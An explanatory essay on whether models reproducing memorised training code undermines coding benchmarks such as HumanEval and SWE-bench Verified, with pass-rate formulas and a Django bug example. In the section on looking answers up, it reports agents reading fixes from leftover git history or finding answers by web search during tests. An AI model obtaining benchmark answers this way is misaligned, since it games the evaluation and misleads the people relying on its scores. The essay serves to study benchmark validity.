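# When a model reproduces training code that passes the tests: is memorisation a validity problem for coding benchmarks?

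## How coding benchmarks are scored, and what memorisation means

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well language models write software. Each task comes with a description of what the code should do, tests (short programs that run the code and check the results) and a reference solution (human-written code that the benchmark treats as correct). The model gets the description and writes code. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. The share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt is its pass rate, or pass@1, which AI companies routinely quote when they release a new model.

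The tests check only what the code does when it runs. A model can pass by working out an answer or by reproducing one from its training data, and the pass rate is the same either way. This matters because language models train on vast amounts of public code, and the tasks and solutions of the best-known benchmarks are also public.

### Short functions: HumanEval and MBPP

Researchers used to grade generated code mostly by comparing its text with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running the code instead, because a correct program may look nothing like the reference. Among their own model's outputs, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. They preferred functional correctness, which judges code by what it does when run, and noted that human developers already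 rely on tests to decide whether to accept new code. Because this standard ignores a program's text, it also ignores whether that text is a copy.

HumanEval, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 164 Python problems. The model receives the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description in English, usually with an example or two, and must write the rest. Its code is then scored on tests that the prompt leaves out, an average of 7.7 per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, which already contained solutions to many existing problem collections. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces alone. They acknowledged that writing a problem by hand does not guarantee that it is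 new. They then published HumanEval on GitHub, so any protection from writing the problems by hand applied mainly to models trained before 2021.

The same paper popularised the usual way of computing a pass rate. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the evaluators generate n attempts at each problem, count the number c that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

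pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If 50 of 200 attempts at a problem pass, pass@1 for that problem is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%, so it helps to check which k a published score uses.

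MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, appeared in the same year. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write 974 small Python tasks, each with a description (typically one sentence), a reference solution and three tests. The solutions average 6.8 lines. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP puts its tests in the prompt, so the model can read them. The crowdworkers could consult the internet, so some of the solutions may not be original. Austin and colleagues found little overlap between the solutions and their own model's training data, but they checked only one model family, which predates the dataset's release.

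### Whole repositories: SWE-bench and its Verified subset

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of real software. These tasks are closer to most programmers' work than isolated seven-line functions are. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project's maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

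In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the full codebase from before the fix. Issues average 195 words and codebases 438,000 lines. The model must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The reference solution, often called the gold patch, is the one a human developer wrote at the time, and it touches 32.8 lines on average. So most of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit and understanding the code around it, which a model that has memorised the fix can skip.

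Two groups of tests grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The model sees neither group, and a single failed test fails the task.

Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests required details that it never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and selected 500 in which the reviewers had not flagged a serious problem (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard version. According to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half the issues date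 from 2020 or earlier. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 39% of the fixes, and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. These are small, old fixes to well-known software, the kind of code that a model is likely to have seen in training.

### A two-line fix: Django task 11099

Task 11099 of SWE-bench Verified requires a very small repair. When someone picks a username on a site built with Django, code called a validator checks the name against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings are allowed. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the string, the brackets list the permitted characters (letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks), the `+` after them means "one or more", and the `$` marks the end.

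The bug comes from the pattern's last character, `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a string but also just before a newline that ends the string, so the validator accepted "joe" followed by a line break. Grosse reported the bug in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, where `\A` and `\Z` match only the absolute start and end of the string. The developer who worked on the fix noticed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in these validators and restored the `^`, making the final pattern `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. Django has two such validators, one for ASCII names and one for names in any script, so the reference solution replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines.

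Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from Django 4.2, lists good and bad usernames for each of two validators, and both bad lists include a name with a trailing newline. The old pattern accepts that name, so the test fails. With `\Z`, the validator rejects it and the test passes. The tests don't check how the pattern is written, so Grosse's version and the official one earn the same credit because they accept and reject the same names.

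A model does not need to remember Django's history to solve this task, because the issue text names the two validators, explains the quirk and gives a working pattern. Brand and Denain note that suggested fixes are normal in real bug reports, and they do not count them as a flaw in the benchmark. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) uses this task to illustrate a method for predicting benchmark scores, and summarises the recorded work of two AI agents (models that run commands and edit files over many steps). Both agents found the file, made the change and checked that names with a trailing newline were now refused. Both wrote `\A…\Z`, as the issue suggested, rather than the reference solution's `^…\Z`, so they appear to have worked from the issue text.

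OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a different case, from an audit in which one model questioned others about the benchmark's tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, was given the identifier `django__django-11099` and asked for the exact task text and patch, without the issue text or codebase. It returned the right file, both validators, the correct line numbers and the two changed lines, character for character. It reproduced the issue less exactly, shortening Grosse's report and giving the suggested pattern as `^…\Z`, which Django adopted but Grosse had not proposed.

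The identifier does not mention usernames or newlines, so the model must have got the fix from its training data, though it is harder to say from which part. The corrected line is in Django's published source code, so any model trained on a recent copy of Django was probably trained on that line. But the published code does not connect the line with 11099, the number of the original pull request. This suggests that the model learned the connection from the pull request itself, the benchmark, or a page that discusses one of them.

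### Memorisation, recall and contamination

It helps to keep apart three things that people often run together when they discuss cases like this one.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is almost certainly contaminated. OpenAI warned when it released the benchmark that the internet text used to train models probably contained the tasks, and Brand and Denain thought it safe to assume that current and future models are trained on the codebases and even the issues. But contamination does not imply memorisation, because a model does not retain everything it trains on.

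Memorisation means that a model has stored specific training text, such as a program or a bug fix, and can reproduce it. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, use a testable definition. A string is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The researchers collected 1,000 passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub, all of which one code model could continue correctly from a 100-token prompt. They then gave other models only 50 tokens. CodeGen-Mono-16B, the largest version of the same model family, reproduced 47% of the continuations exactly. Because the passages were picked for being easy to extract, the figure is a poor guide to how much of all code a model memorises. The results do show that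 code models store passages of code, and in these tests larger models stored more.

A search for exact copies would miss a program that a model had copied with one variable renamed. *The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked for "clones" of HumanEval's reference solutions: code that differs from the reference only in layout and comments, code that also differs in names and constants, and code with whole statements added, removed or altered. Looser matching can catch more copies, but it also flags more code that was written independently. HumanEval's reference solutions average only 54 tokens, so some matches may well be coincidences.

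Recall means using memorised material to answer a particular task. Gemini 3 Flash had clearly memorised the fix to task 11099, but OpenAI's demonstration tested the model's memory outside a benchmark run. In a real run, the model would also see the issue and the code, and it might use the memorised patch, reason from the bug report, or do both.

Retrieval is also a matter of degree. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts graded what models could say about SWE-bench Verified tasks before the models had any access to the code. The lowest grade meant that a model said nothing specific to the task. The next grades were for naming the affected files or functions, then for describing the logic of the repair, and the highest was for giving actual lines of the patch or details of the tests. Every model showed some leak on more than 65% of the tasks and reached the top grade on more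 than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, because a model that knows Django well may guess the right file from the subject of an issue.

### Looking the answer up

Besides drawing on what it learned in training, an agent with access to a search engine or a command line can find the solution during the test. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, distinguish this from contamination in training and observe that ordinary scoring gives the same credit for an answer the agent found as for one it worked out. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades the problem by how much the agent finds. In the mildest cases, the search results contain web addresses that name the benchmark. In more serious cases, the agent finds a page with the material used to build the question, and in the most serious, it finds a page with both the question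 and its answer.

In coding tests, the leak may be in the test environment. Software projects record every change in a system called git, and the public copies of SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of repository tasks, included changes made after the bug was fixed. An agent that browsed this record could read the solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that deleting the later history lowered the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from 57.45% to 50.58%. Evaluators can fix this kind of leak by cleaning the environment or cutting off the internet, and a log of the agent's commands will often show that it happened. Memorised code is stored in the model, so changing the test environment doesn't remove it, and the model can use it without running any commands.

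### What a pass is evidence of

If a model attempts task 11099 in the ordinary way and submits `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, it may have recalled the official patch, or it may have read the issue, seen that only the end of the pattern was wrong and changed as little as possible, much as the human developer did. The code and the test result are the same in both cases.

In testing theory, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a test score. The dispute is over whether a pass rate still supports the conclusions people draw from it when models pass by reproducing memorised code.

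One view is that reproducing familiar code is harmless if it is right for the task (benign reuse), because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model produces working code. A second view is that recall causes inflation, the part of a pass rate that the model would not have earned without prior exposure to the tasks, and so hides weak reasoning behind a good score. A third view is that the answer depends on what is being claimed about the model, because the same pass rate can be sound evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

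## The case that correct reproduced code does no harm

Few researchers have argued in print that a benchmark score is just as good when the model recalled the answers. Arguments that support this view come from several fields, including software engineering and learning theory, though most of the people who make them don't go nearly that far. Together, these arguments make a better case than the claim that the code works does alone.

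### Users want code that works

Someone who asks for a program wants it to run correctly, and it makes no difference to them whether the model worked it out or remembered it. If the tests fairly check what the program should do, a pass means the user got what they wanted, so there is no reason to lower the score for recalled code.

Chen and colleagues supplied part of this argument when they chose to grade code by running it. But they tried to keep known solutions out of HumanEval, and they did not conclude that recall was harmless.

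Researchers in automated program repair, which builds software to fix bugs with little or no human help, have used several standards of correctness. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024) give examples from their review of the field in *Automated Program Repair*. The developers of the SynFix system count a fix as correct if it passes the tests, while those of VRepair require it to be equivalent in meaning to the human fix. Renzullo and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, though the differences make results hard to compare. A memorised copy of the human fix is correct under either definition.

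But nobody needs the benchmark's bugs fixed again. Django's developers, for example, repaired the username validator long ago. A benchmark score matters because people expect it to predict how the model will do on tasks nobody has solved yet, and a recalled solution may be a poor guide to that. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* that accuracy alone does not show what a model does when a familiar-looking task needs a different solution.

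A defender can reply that prediction and correctness are separate matters. A developer with a bug and good tests for it can accept a working patch without asking how the model produced it. That seems right, but it only justifies accepting that one patch. To predict how many of the next hundred will work, the defender needs some reason to think that recall will be about as useful in real work as it was on the benchmark.

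### Programmers reuse code too

Reproducing correct code may do no harm because programming is repetitive. Programmers rarely write everything from scratch, and few people would think less of a program because its author had written a similar loop before. It would be odd to penalise a model for reusing code when competent programmers do the same.

Zhang and colleagues defend part of this argument, though they do not claim that recalled benchmark answers are harmless. Correct programs often share library calls, standard set-up code and well-known algorithms, so penalising similarity alone would penalise useful knowledge. They call code reuse "not inherently harmful", but count it as benign only where the code is still right for the task. Most of their paper concerns the opposite case, for which they propose a Harmful Memorization Index.

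In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) studied how repetitive code is by asking how much of a new project a programmer could finish if a broken keyboard meant they could only paste from existing software. To estimate this, they searched each of 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, about 420 million lines in all, for runs of tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the collection. They ignored matches between duplicate files because they wanted to measure similarity that arises without deliberate copying.

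The table gives the share of the median project's tokens that fell inside a matching run. The ranges cover the three languages. The last column also counts runs that differ only in names, such as those of variables and functions.

| Length of run | Roughly, in lines | Exact match | Match apart from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 | 54.5–69.5% | 97.9–98.3% |
| 20 tokens | 3 | 3.2–9.6% | 48.1–72.2% |
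| 35 tokens | 5 | 0.9–4.1% | 9.8–23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 11 | 0.1–2.0% | 1.6–4.9% |

So somebody has already written nearly every line, give or take the names, but hardly any passage of eleven lines.

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, trained simple language models on ten Java projects and on English text. These models predict the next token from the few before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs. After `for(i=0;i<10`, for example, the next characters are very probably `;i++){`. The researchers measured the models' uncertainty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options. For English it levelled off at just under 8 bits, or nearly 256 options per token. For code it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits, or fewer than four options. Programmers therefore have little choice in much of what they type, and two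 people who solve the same small problem may well write much the same code.

Programmers also copy whole files. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, summarises a count of duplicates on GitHub that Lopes, Máj and colleagues published in 2017. Even though they left out forks, which are openly declared copies of a project, only 60% of Java files were distinct, compared with 29% for Python, 27% for C++ and 6% for JavaScript. In a sample they checked by hand, most duplicates came from libraries that developers had copied into their own projects. In a larger and more recent count, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, found that 80% of open-source projects contained at least one file copied from another project. Only 6.9% of distinct file versions had ever been copied, so the copying was concentrated in a small part of the code. Most of the 374 developers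 who responded to their survey wrote code expecting others to reuse it, and those who had copied files were not much worried about bugs in them.

All this makes it hard to treat copying as a failing in itself. It is a weaker defence of recalling a complete benchmark answer, because the repetition that Gabel and Su measured is mostly in short pieces. Code in their collection averages about seven tokens a line, so a 33-line SWE-bench patch would have more than 200 tokens, far beyond the length at which code stops repeating by chance. The comparison is rough, since their study did not include Python and a patch often consists of several short, scattered edits. Even so, a programmer who knows the usual idioms has learned the parts of such a patch but would still have to work out how to put them together.

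Whole-file copying does not fill the gap either. A developer who copies a library has usually searched for it and judged that it fits, which takes some skill. A model may be making a similar judgement when it recalls a fix, but passing the original task is weak evidence of this, because the memorised answer is certain to fit that task.

The defender's best reply is that many benchmark tasks, such as the Django username fix, are small enough for the idiom argument to cover them. An experienced Python programmer may know how `$` and `\Z` differ, and a model that has learned the same fact from thousands of files has learned something useful. But Gemini 3 Flash also produced the fix when OpenAI gave it only the task's identifier in an audit. Unlike the fact about `\Z`, which will help with other people's code, the link between the number 11099 and one patch is almost useless outside the benchmark.

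Duplicated code can also distort measurements. Máj points out that a researcher who analysed JavaScript files without removing the copies would end up describing jQuery, a very widely copied library, and little else. Each developer was sensible to copy it, but the copies still make the sample unrepresentative. Similarly, recall may be good programming practice and still make a benchmark's pass rate a poor estimate of how the model does in general.

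Some harms from copying have nothing to do with scores. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found more than 40,000 memorised snippets in 20,000 outputs from a model called CodeParrot. Their examples include a function under an open-source licence whose terms a user could breach without knowing it, a database query open to a well-known attack, and somebody's login details. Jahanshahi and colleagues list similar legal and security risks when people copy code. These risks are good reasons to be careful with a model's output, but they would exist without coding benchmarks.

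### Real work includes familiar problems

If everyday software resembles the software in the training data, knowing that software is part of the job. Companies hire Django developers for their knowledge of Django. On this argument, a test that stripped out everything familiar would underrate a model, just as an interview in an invented programming language would underrate a good candidate.

Bugs also recur. Renzullo and colleagues say that memorisation may help a model to repair bugs that duplicate ones it has seen. Copying may be one reason such duplicates exist. Jahanshahi and colleagues warn that developers who copy a file also copy its faults, which can survive in other projects after the original developers have fixed them. If someone had pasted Django's old username validator into another project, that project would have the same bug, and a model that remembered Django's fix could repair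 it at once.

There is some reason to expect models to memorise useful code. Yang and colleagues found that the more often a passage occurred in CodeParrot's training data, the more often it appeared in the model's output. Code with many copies is generally code that many people have wanted. Benchmark solutions could be an exception, since researchers who republish the benchmark may have put many copies online.

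Renzullo and colleagues themselves take the opposite view. In the same passage, they call memorisation problematic in a model that is expected to generalise, and elsewhere they warn that contamination tends to produce results that are not achieved in practice. They reviewed 118 papers on program repair from 2018 to 2023, and found five that used large language models without considering the problem.

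Whether memorisation is a worry depends largely on how closely the benchmark resembles users' work. SWE-bench Verified doesn't represent anyone's workload well. Nearly half its tasks are bugs in Django itself, whereas most Django users are building their own websites with it, and up-to-date copies of Django already include the fixes. Every task in the benchmark matches a published bug, so recall would help these users as much as it helps on the benchmark only if nearly all their own bugs matched published ones too.

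Hindle and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the knowledge carries over. They trained a model on each of their ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from any of the others. Each project seems to have its own vocabulary and habits, so memorising one is only of limited help with the next. Their models were tiny by current standards, and a modern one trained on millions of projects has far more to draw on, but the public data it learns from doesn't include a company's private code.

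The argument is stronger when it concerns general familiarity. When Hindle and colleagues sorted Linux applications by purpose, they found a good deal of repetition among programs of the same kind, such as web tools, and much less between kinds. A model that knows how web frameworks usually handle usernames should therefore have a real advantage on a new website, and it would be a mistake to treat that advantage as cheating. An evaluator could also draw tasks from a company's actual stream of bugs, including duplicates, so that recall would help on the benchmark exactly as often as it helps in the work. SWE-bench was not built that way, and it is hard to say how far off its scores are without knowing how often real bugs are duplicates.

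### Memorising rare examples can improve accuracy

The last argument is mathematical. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that in some settings a model has to memorise training data to be as accurate as possible. This counts against the common assumption that a model which memorises its training data has failed to learn the general pattern.

Feldman's setting is classification, in which a model assigns each item a label, such as "bird" for a photograph. An example counts as memorised if the model gets its label right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong otherwise. Formally, for training example i:

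mem(i) = P(correct label for i after training on all the data) − P(correct label for i after training on all the data except i)

A value near 1 means that the model relies entirely on having seen that example.

Feldman then assumes that the data has a long tail, with a few common types of item and a great many rare ones. A collection of bird photographs might have thousands of sparrows and a single picture of a rare species from an odd angle. There is no way to tell from the data whether that picture is an outlier that will never matter again or the only example so far of a type that will turn up occasionally. If such types make up a large enough share of the data, ignoring all the one-off examples noticeably lowers accuracy, so the best policy is to memorise every one of them, including the outliers.

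The theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In the simplest version, every item has a fixed correct label and the training data contains n examples. For any learning method and any such dataset:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + Σ τ(ℓ) · m(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, n

Here m(ℓ) is the expected number of different items that occur exactly ℓ times in the training data and that the trained model still labels wrongly. The price of each such mistake is τ(ℓ), the item's expected frequency in future data, given that it came up ℓ times in n:

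τ(ℓ) = E[α^(ℓ+1) · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

Here α is the item's true frequency, which the learner does not know, and E is the average over the values α might have. The fraction is a weighted average of α that favours the values most consistent with seeing the item ℓ times. The proof assumes that an item's label carries no information about its frequency. A wrong answer on a known item therefore raises the expected error by exactly that item's expected share of future cases, and the best possible learner answers every item it has seen correctly and makes its best guess on the rest.

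Feldman works through an example with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. An item seen once in training has an expected future frequency of only about one in 106,000, but such items make up about 17% of the training examples. With ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the roughly 15% it could have achieved.

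Experiments support this too. In later work on image datasets, Feldman and Zhang found that removing the memorised examples from the training data made models significantly less accurate. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training data and one in the test data. Removing the training image made the model much worse on the matching test image and had little effect on anything else.

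Software probably also has a long tail of rarely used functions and strange bugs that appear only once in the training data, and a model that forgot them all would be worse at coding. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. Most programs are new combinations of old parts, so this ability would be useful in a coding model.

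The theorem is about labels, however, and a bug fix is much more complicated than a label. Feldman mentions later work which found that, for some kinds of data, the best learners must memorise information about whole examples, but that is still not a result about programs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent more typical datasets. According to *SoK* (2023), another survey, not every memorised example significantly affects even one test case, and some are mislabelled or useless.

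Feldman's argument for memorising an example also requires that the learner could not have worked out the answer from the rest of the data. This condition matters more as models improve. If a model can find the fix by reasoning from the Django bug report, the argument does not show that it needed to memorise the patch.

Even if the theorem applied to code, it would not make memorised tasks good test items. In Feldman's model, memorising a one-off example helps in proportion to how often the same item, or something like it, comes up again. In the worked example, each one-off accounts for about one future case in 106,000. A benchmark of 500 tasks gives each task a weight of one in 500, however rarely that bug occurs in practice. If a model has memorised the answers, its score therefore reflects how much the tasks count in the benchmark, not how often they come up in real use.

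Feldman's definition leads to the same point. On average over possible datasets, the mean of mem(i) equals the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Feldman notes that image and text classifiers typically score 95–100% on the examples they trained on, but often only 50–80% on new ones. A classifier may need to memorise to reach 80% on new examples, but no one would report its 100% on training examples as its accuracy.

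The theory does support leaving memorised examples in the model. Feldman cites experiments with a training method that limits how much a model can retain about any single example. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of photographed house numbers. If code behaves similarly, removing the rare bug fixes from the training data to protect a benchmark might make the model worse at programming. Testing the model on bugs it has not seen would avoid that loss of performance.

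## The case that reproduced code makes a score misleading

By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and had asked other developers to stop too. It said that many of the tests were faulty and that the models had trained on the solutions. OpenAI compared such training to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

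Critics of coding benchmarks make two complaints about reproduced code. The first is that recall inflates the pass rate. The second is that the tests conceal how a model arrived at a fix, because they give the same pass to a model that worked it out and to one that recalled it and could not have solved the task any other way. Critics usually make the two complaints together, but a benchmark can have very little inflation and still conceal a good deal.

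### Duplicated files and hand-written problems

The worry is older than today's coding models. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked at earlier systems that predicted a programmer's next token or suggested function names. Researchers typically tested these systems by collecting files from GitHub and splitting them randomly into training and test sets. Programmers copy files so often that many test files had a near-copy in the training set. In one widely used JavaScript collection, about 24% of the test files would have one.

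Allamanis trained a small language model on that collection and scored it on the test files with and without the copies. It predicted 55.1% of tokens correctly with the copies and 49.1% without them. For identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6% when the copies were removed. About half of the model's apparent skill at predicting names therefore came from files it had, in effect, already seen.

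The same paper treats a reported score as a weighted average:

reported score = (1 − d) × score on distinct files + d × score on extra copies

Here d is the share of files that are extra copies. Subtracting the score on distinct files from both sides gives the error, d × (score on extra copies − score on distinct files). Even a large number of copies therefore has little effect on the score if the model does no better on them than on distinct files.

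Allamanis also wrote that duplicates shared between the training and test sets give "the illusion that the model generalizes". In one experiment, a model that suggested function names scored 51.0 on a standard accuracy measure when the test set included duplicates and 44.7 when it did not. The same kind of model, trained without duplicates, scored 46.0 on the test set without them. So the duplicates raised the score a researcher would have published but lowered the performance a user would have got. The second effect was small, and another model showed the reverse.

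Chen and colleagues had a similar worry in 2021. Their training data came from 54 million GitHub repositories, so they wrote the HumanEval problems by hand. This precaution stopped working once the problems were public. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts and found each of them at least 43 times. They also suspected that problems leak indirectly, because developers often train models on exercises that another model has written, and some of these closely resemble benchmark problems. When they added one popular set of such exercises to a model's training, its HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on a new test they had written did not change. The new test is harder, so it may have missed a modest improvement, but this result is what one would expect if the exercises mainly taught the model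 to do HumanEval problems.

### A formula for inflation

To find out how much recall adds to a pass rate, we need to compare that rate with the one the same model would have reached if it had never seen the tasks. Suppose that a model recalls the solutions to a share e of the tasks and passes a fraction r of these. Let g be the fraction of the same tasks that it would have passed without exposure, and u the fraction it passes of all the other tasks. If exposure makes no difference to those other tasks, then:

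reported pass rate = e·r + (1 − e)·u

pass rate without exposure = e·g + (1 − e)·u

inflation = e(r − g)

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and the model recalls 100 of them, so e = 0.2. The model passes 95 of those 100 but would have passed 65 without exposure. Inflation is 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If the model also passes 65% of the other 400 tasks, its reported pass rate is 71% instead of the 65% it would have had without exposure.

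Now suppose the model would have passed 95 of the 100 recalled tasks without recalling the solutions. Then g = 0.95 and inflation is zero. The model has memorised the same solutions and produces the same code, and the reported pass rate is still 71%. Only g has changed, and nobody can observe g in an ordinary benchmark run.

An evaluator therefore cannot work out inflation from the amount of text that the training data and the benchmark share. Even if the evaluator knew which 100 tasks the model had recalled and that it passed 95 of them, inflation could be anywhere from 19 points, if the model would have failed them all without recall, to slightly below zero, if it would have passed them all. OpenAI's remark that students who have seen the answers "will certainly do better" is too strong, because a student who would have got everything right anyway gains nothing from seeing them.

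For a single task, r − g equals mem(i), Feldman's measure of memorisation. Measuring it directly requires training the model again without that task, which is far too expensive for a large commercial model.

Researchers therefore look for a substitute for g. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, search the training data for text that overlaps with each benchmark question, and call the questions without significant overlap clean. Their "estimated performance gain" is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean questions. If e is now the share of questions that overlap, r the score on those and c the score on the clean ones, a little algebra gives:

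estimated gain = [e·r + (1 − e)·c] − c = e(r − c)

This is the inflation formula with c in place of g. It gives the right answer if the model, without exposure, would have done equally well on both groups of tasks. In the example above, c is 0.65 and the estimated gain is 6 points, whatever the value of g. But the true gain is zero if the familiar tasks are easy, with g = 0.95, and 12 points if they are hard, with g = 0.35. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such methods show only a correlation.

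Estimates made this way suggest that high overlap with training data does not always inflate a benchmark score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) used the method of Singh and colleagues and classed 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, as contaminated, but estimated virtually no effect on the score. On two other benchmarks, both the overlap and the estimated gain were high.

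A controlled experiment avoids the problem of finding a substitute. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia together with sentences labelled by sentiment. They randomly chose which test sentences to include in the training text, so the score on the omitted sentences is a fair estimate of g. In one run, the model was 15 points better at filling in the labels of sentences it had seen, but less than one point better at classifying their sentiment. When each sentence appeared 200 times in the training text, the classification advantage grew to almost 40 points. These were small models classifying sentences, so the figures are weak evidence about coding agents, but they show that a model can memorise answers and make almost no use of them.

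Overlap is also an uncertain guide to r. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build a whole codebase from a specification, then checks how many 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original project. Some recent Claude models showed the strongest signs of memorisation, but even substantial overlap was far from guaranteeing that the code worked.

Memorisation also tends to inflate scores less as models improve, other things being equal. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified are small, and a model that can do a day's programming unaided would probably solve many of them without having seen them. As g rises towards r, the same amount of recall adds less to the score. The scores of the best current models may therefore be less inflated than those of models from a few years ago, even if the newer models have memorised more.

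### How a pass can conceal weak reasoning

Matton and colleagues gave a popular commercial model some HumanEval prompts, cut short so that they no longer specified what the function should do. In the published examples, the model still returned the benchmark's exact solution, which it could not have worked out from the prompt. If it had received the full prompt, the same output would have looked like competent programming.

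Reproducing training code demonstrates recall, but it does not show that the model was incapable of solving the problem, since HumanEval's problems are fairly easy. The worry is that recall prevents the evaluator from telling whether the model could have solved the problem without it. Suppose that two models recall solutions to the 100 tasks in the example and each passes 95. If they had not seen those solutions in training, one would have passed 95 and the other 30. Their results on these tasks are identical, although one is a much better programmer.

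Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that a model whose high accuracy comes from memorisation may do badly on new data. They cite research on Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested on HumanEval. In that research, Codex completed practice problems without being given the full description, and when the problems were changed slightly, it tended to give the solutions to the original versions.

Reproduced code can make a score misleading even when it inflates the overall pass rate only slightly, because the inflation may be concentrated in one part of the benchmark. Reviewers estimated that about 9% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, or some 45 tasks, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. If a model recalled the fixes for ten of these tasks and passed them all, when it would otherwise have passed two, the eight extra passes would add only 1.6 points to its overall pass rate,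 which few people would notice. They would add nearly 18 points to its pass rate on the 45 harder tasks, however, and badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the model could handle difficult bugs.

Even when inflation is zero, the recalled tasks provide very little evidence about the model's reasoning. When g = 0.95, the pass rate of 71% is correct, but the evaluator cannot tell this from the results. The model would have passed 95 of the recalled tasks without recall, but because it recalled the code, those passes are not evidence that it could solve the tasks itself. The evaluator ran 500 tasks and learned about the model's reasoning from at most 400.

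Recall may also replace only one step of the work, either finding the right file or writing the change. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) argue in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that memorisation could compromise either step, because a model may associate an issue with a particular file. A model that remembers where the bug is may still have to work out the fix, and its pass would conceal only that it is poor at searching. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* provides some evidence for this. It reports that when researchers disguised the names and layout of familiar projects, agents solved fewer tasks and spent most of their additional steps finding their way around.

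As scores approach 100%, it becomes harder to detect a weakness hidden by reproduced code, because few failures are left to reveal it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, reports that the leading systems now solve almost every task. Its rules stop agents from looking up the fixes during the test, but the fixes were public before the models were trained. The systems may well be good enough to deserve these scores, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

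Ruling out recall would not settle whether a model reasoned. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from near-exact retrieval of text and from what it calls comprehension, in which a model answers correctly however the question is worded because it has learned which words and ideas go together. A model could pass a coding task this way without having memorised the solution, so a pass is weaker evidence of step-by-step reasoning than critics of memorisation sometimes assume, even on a task the model has never seen.

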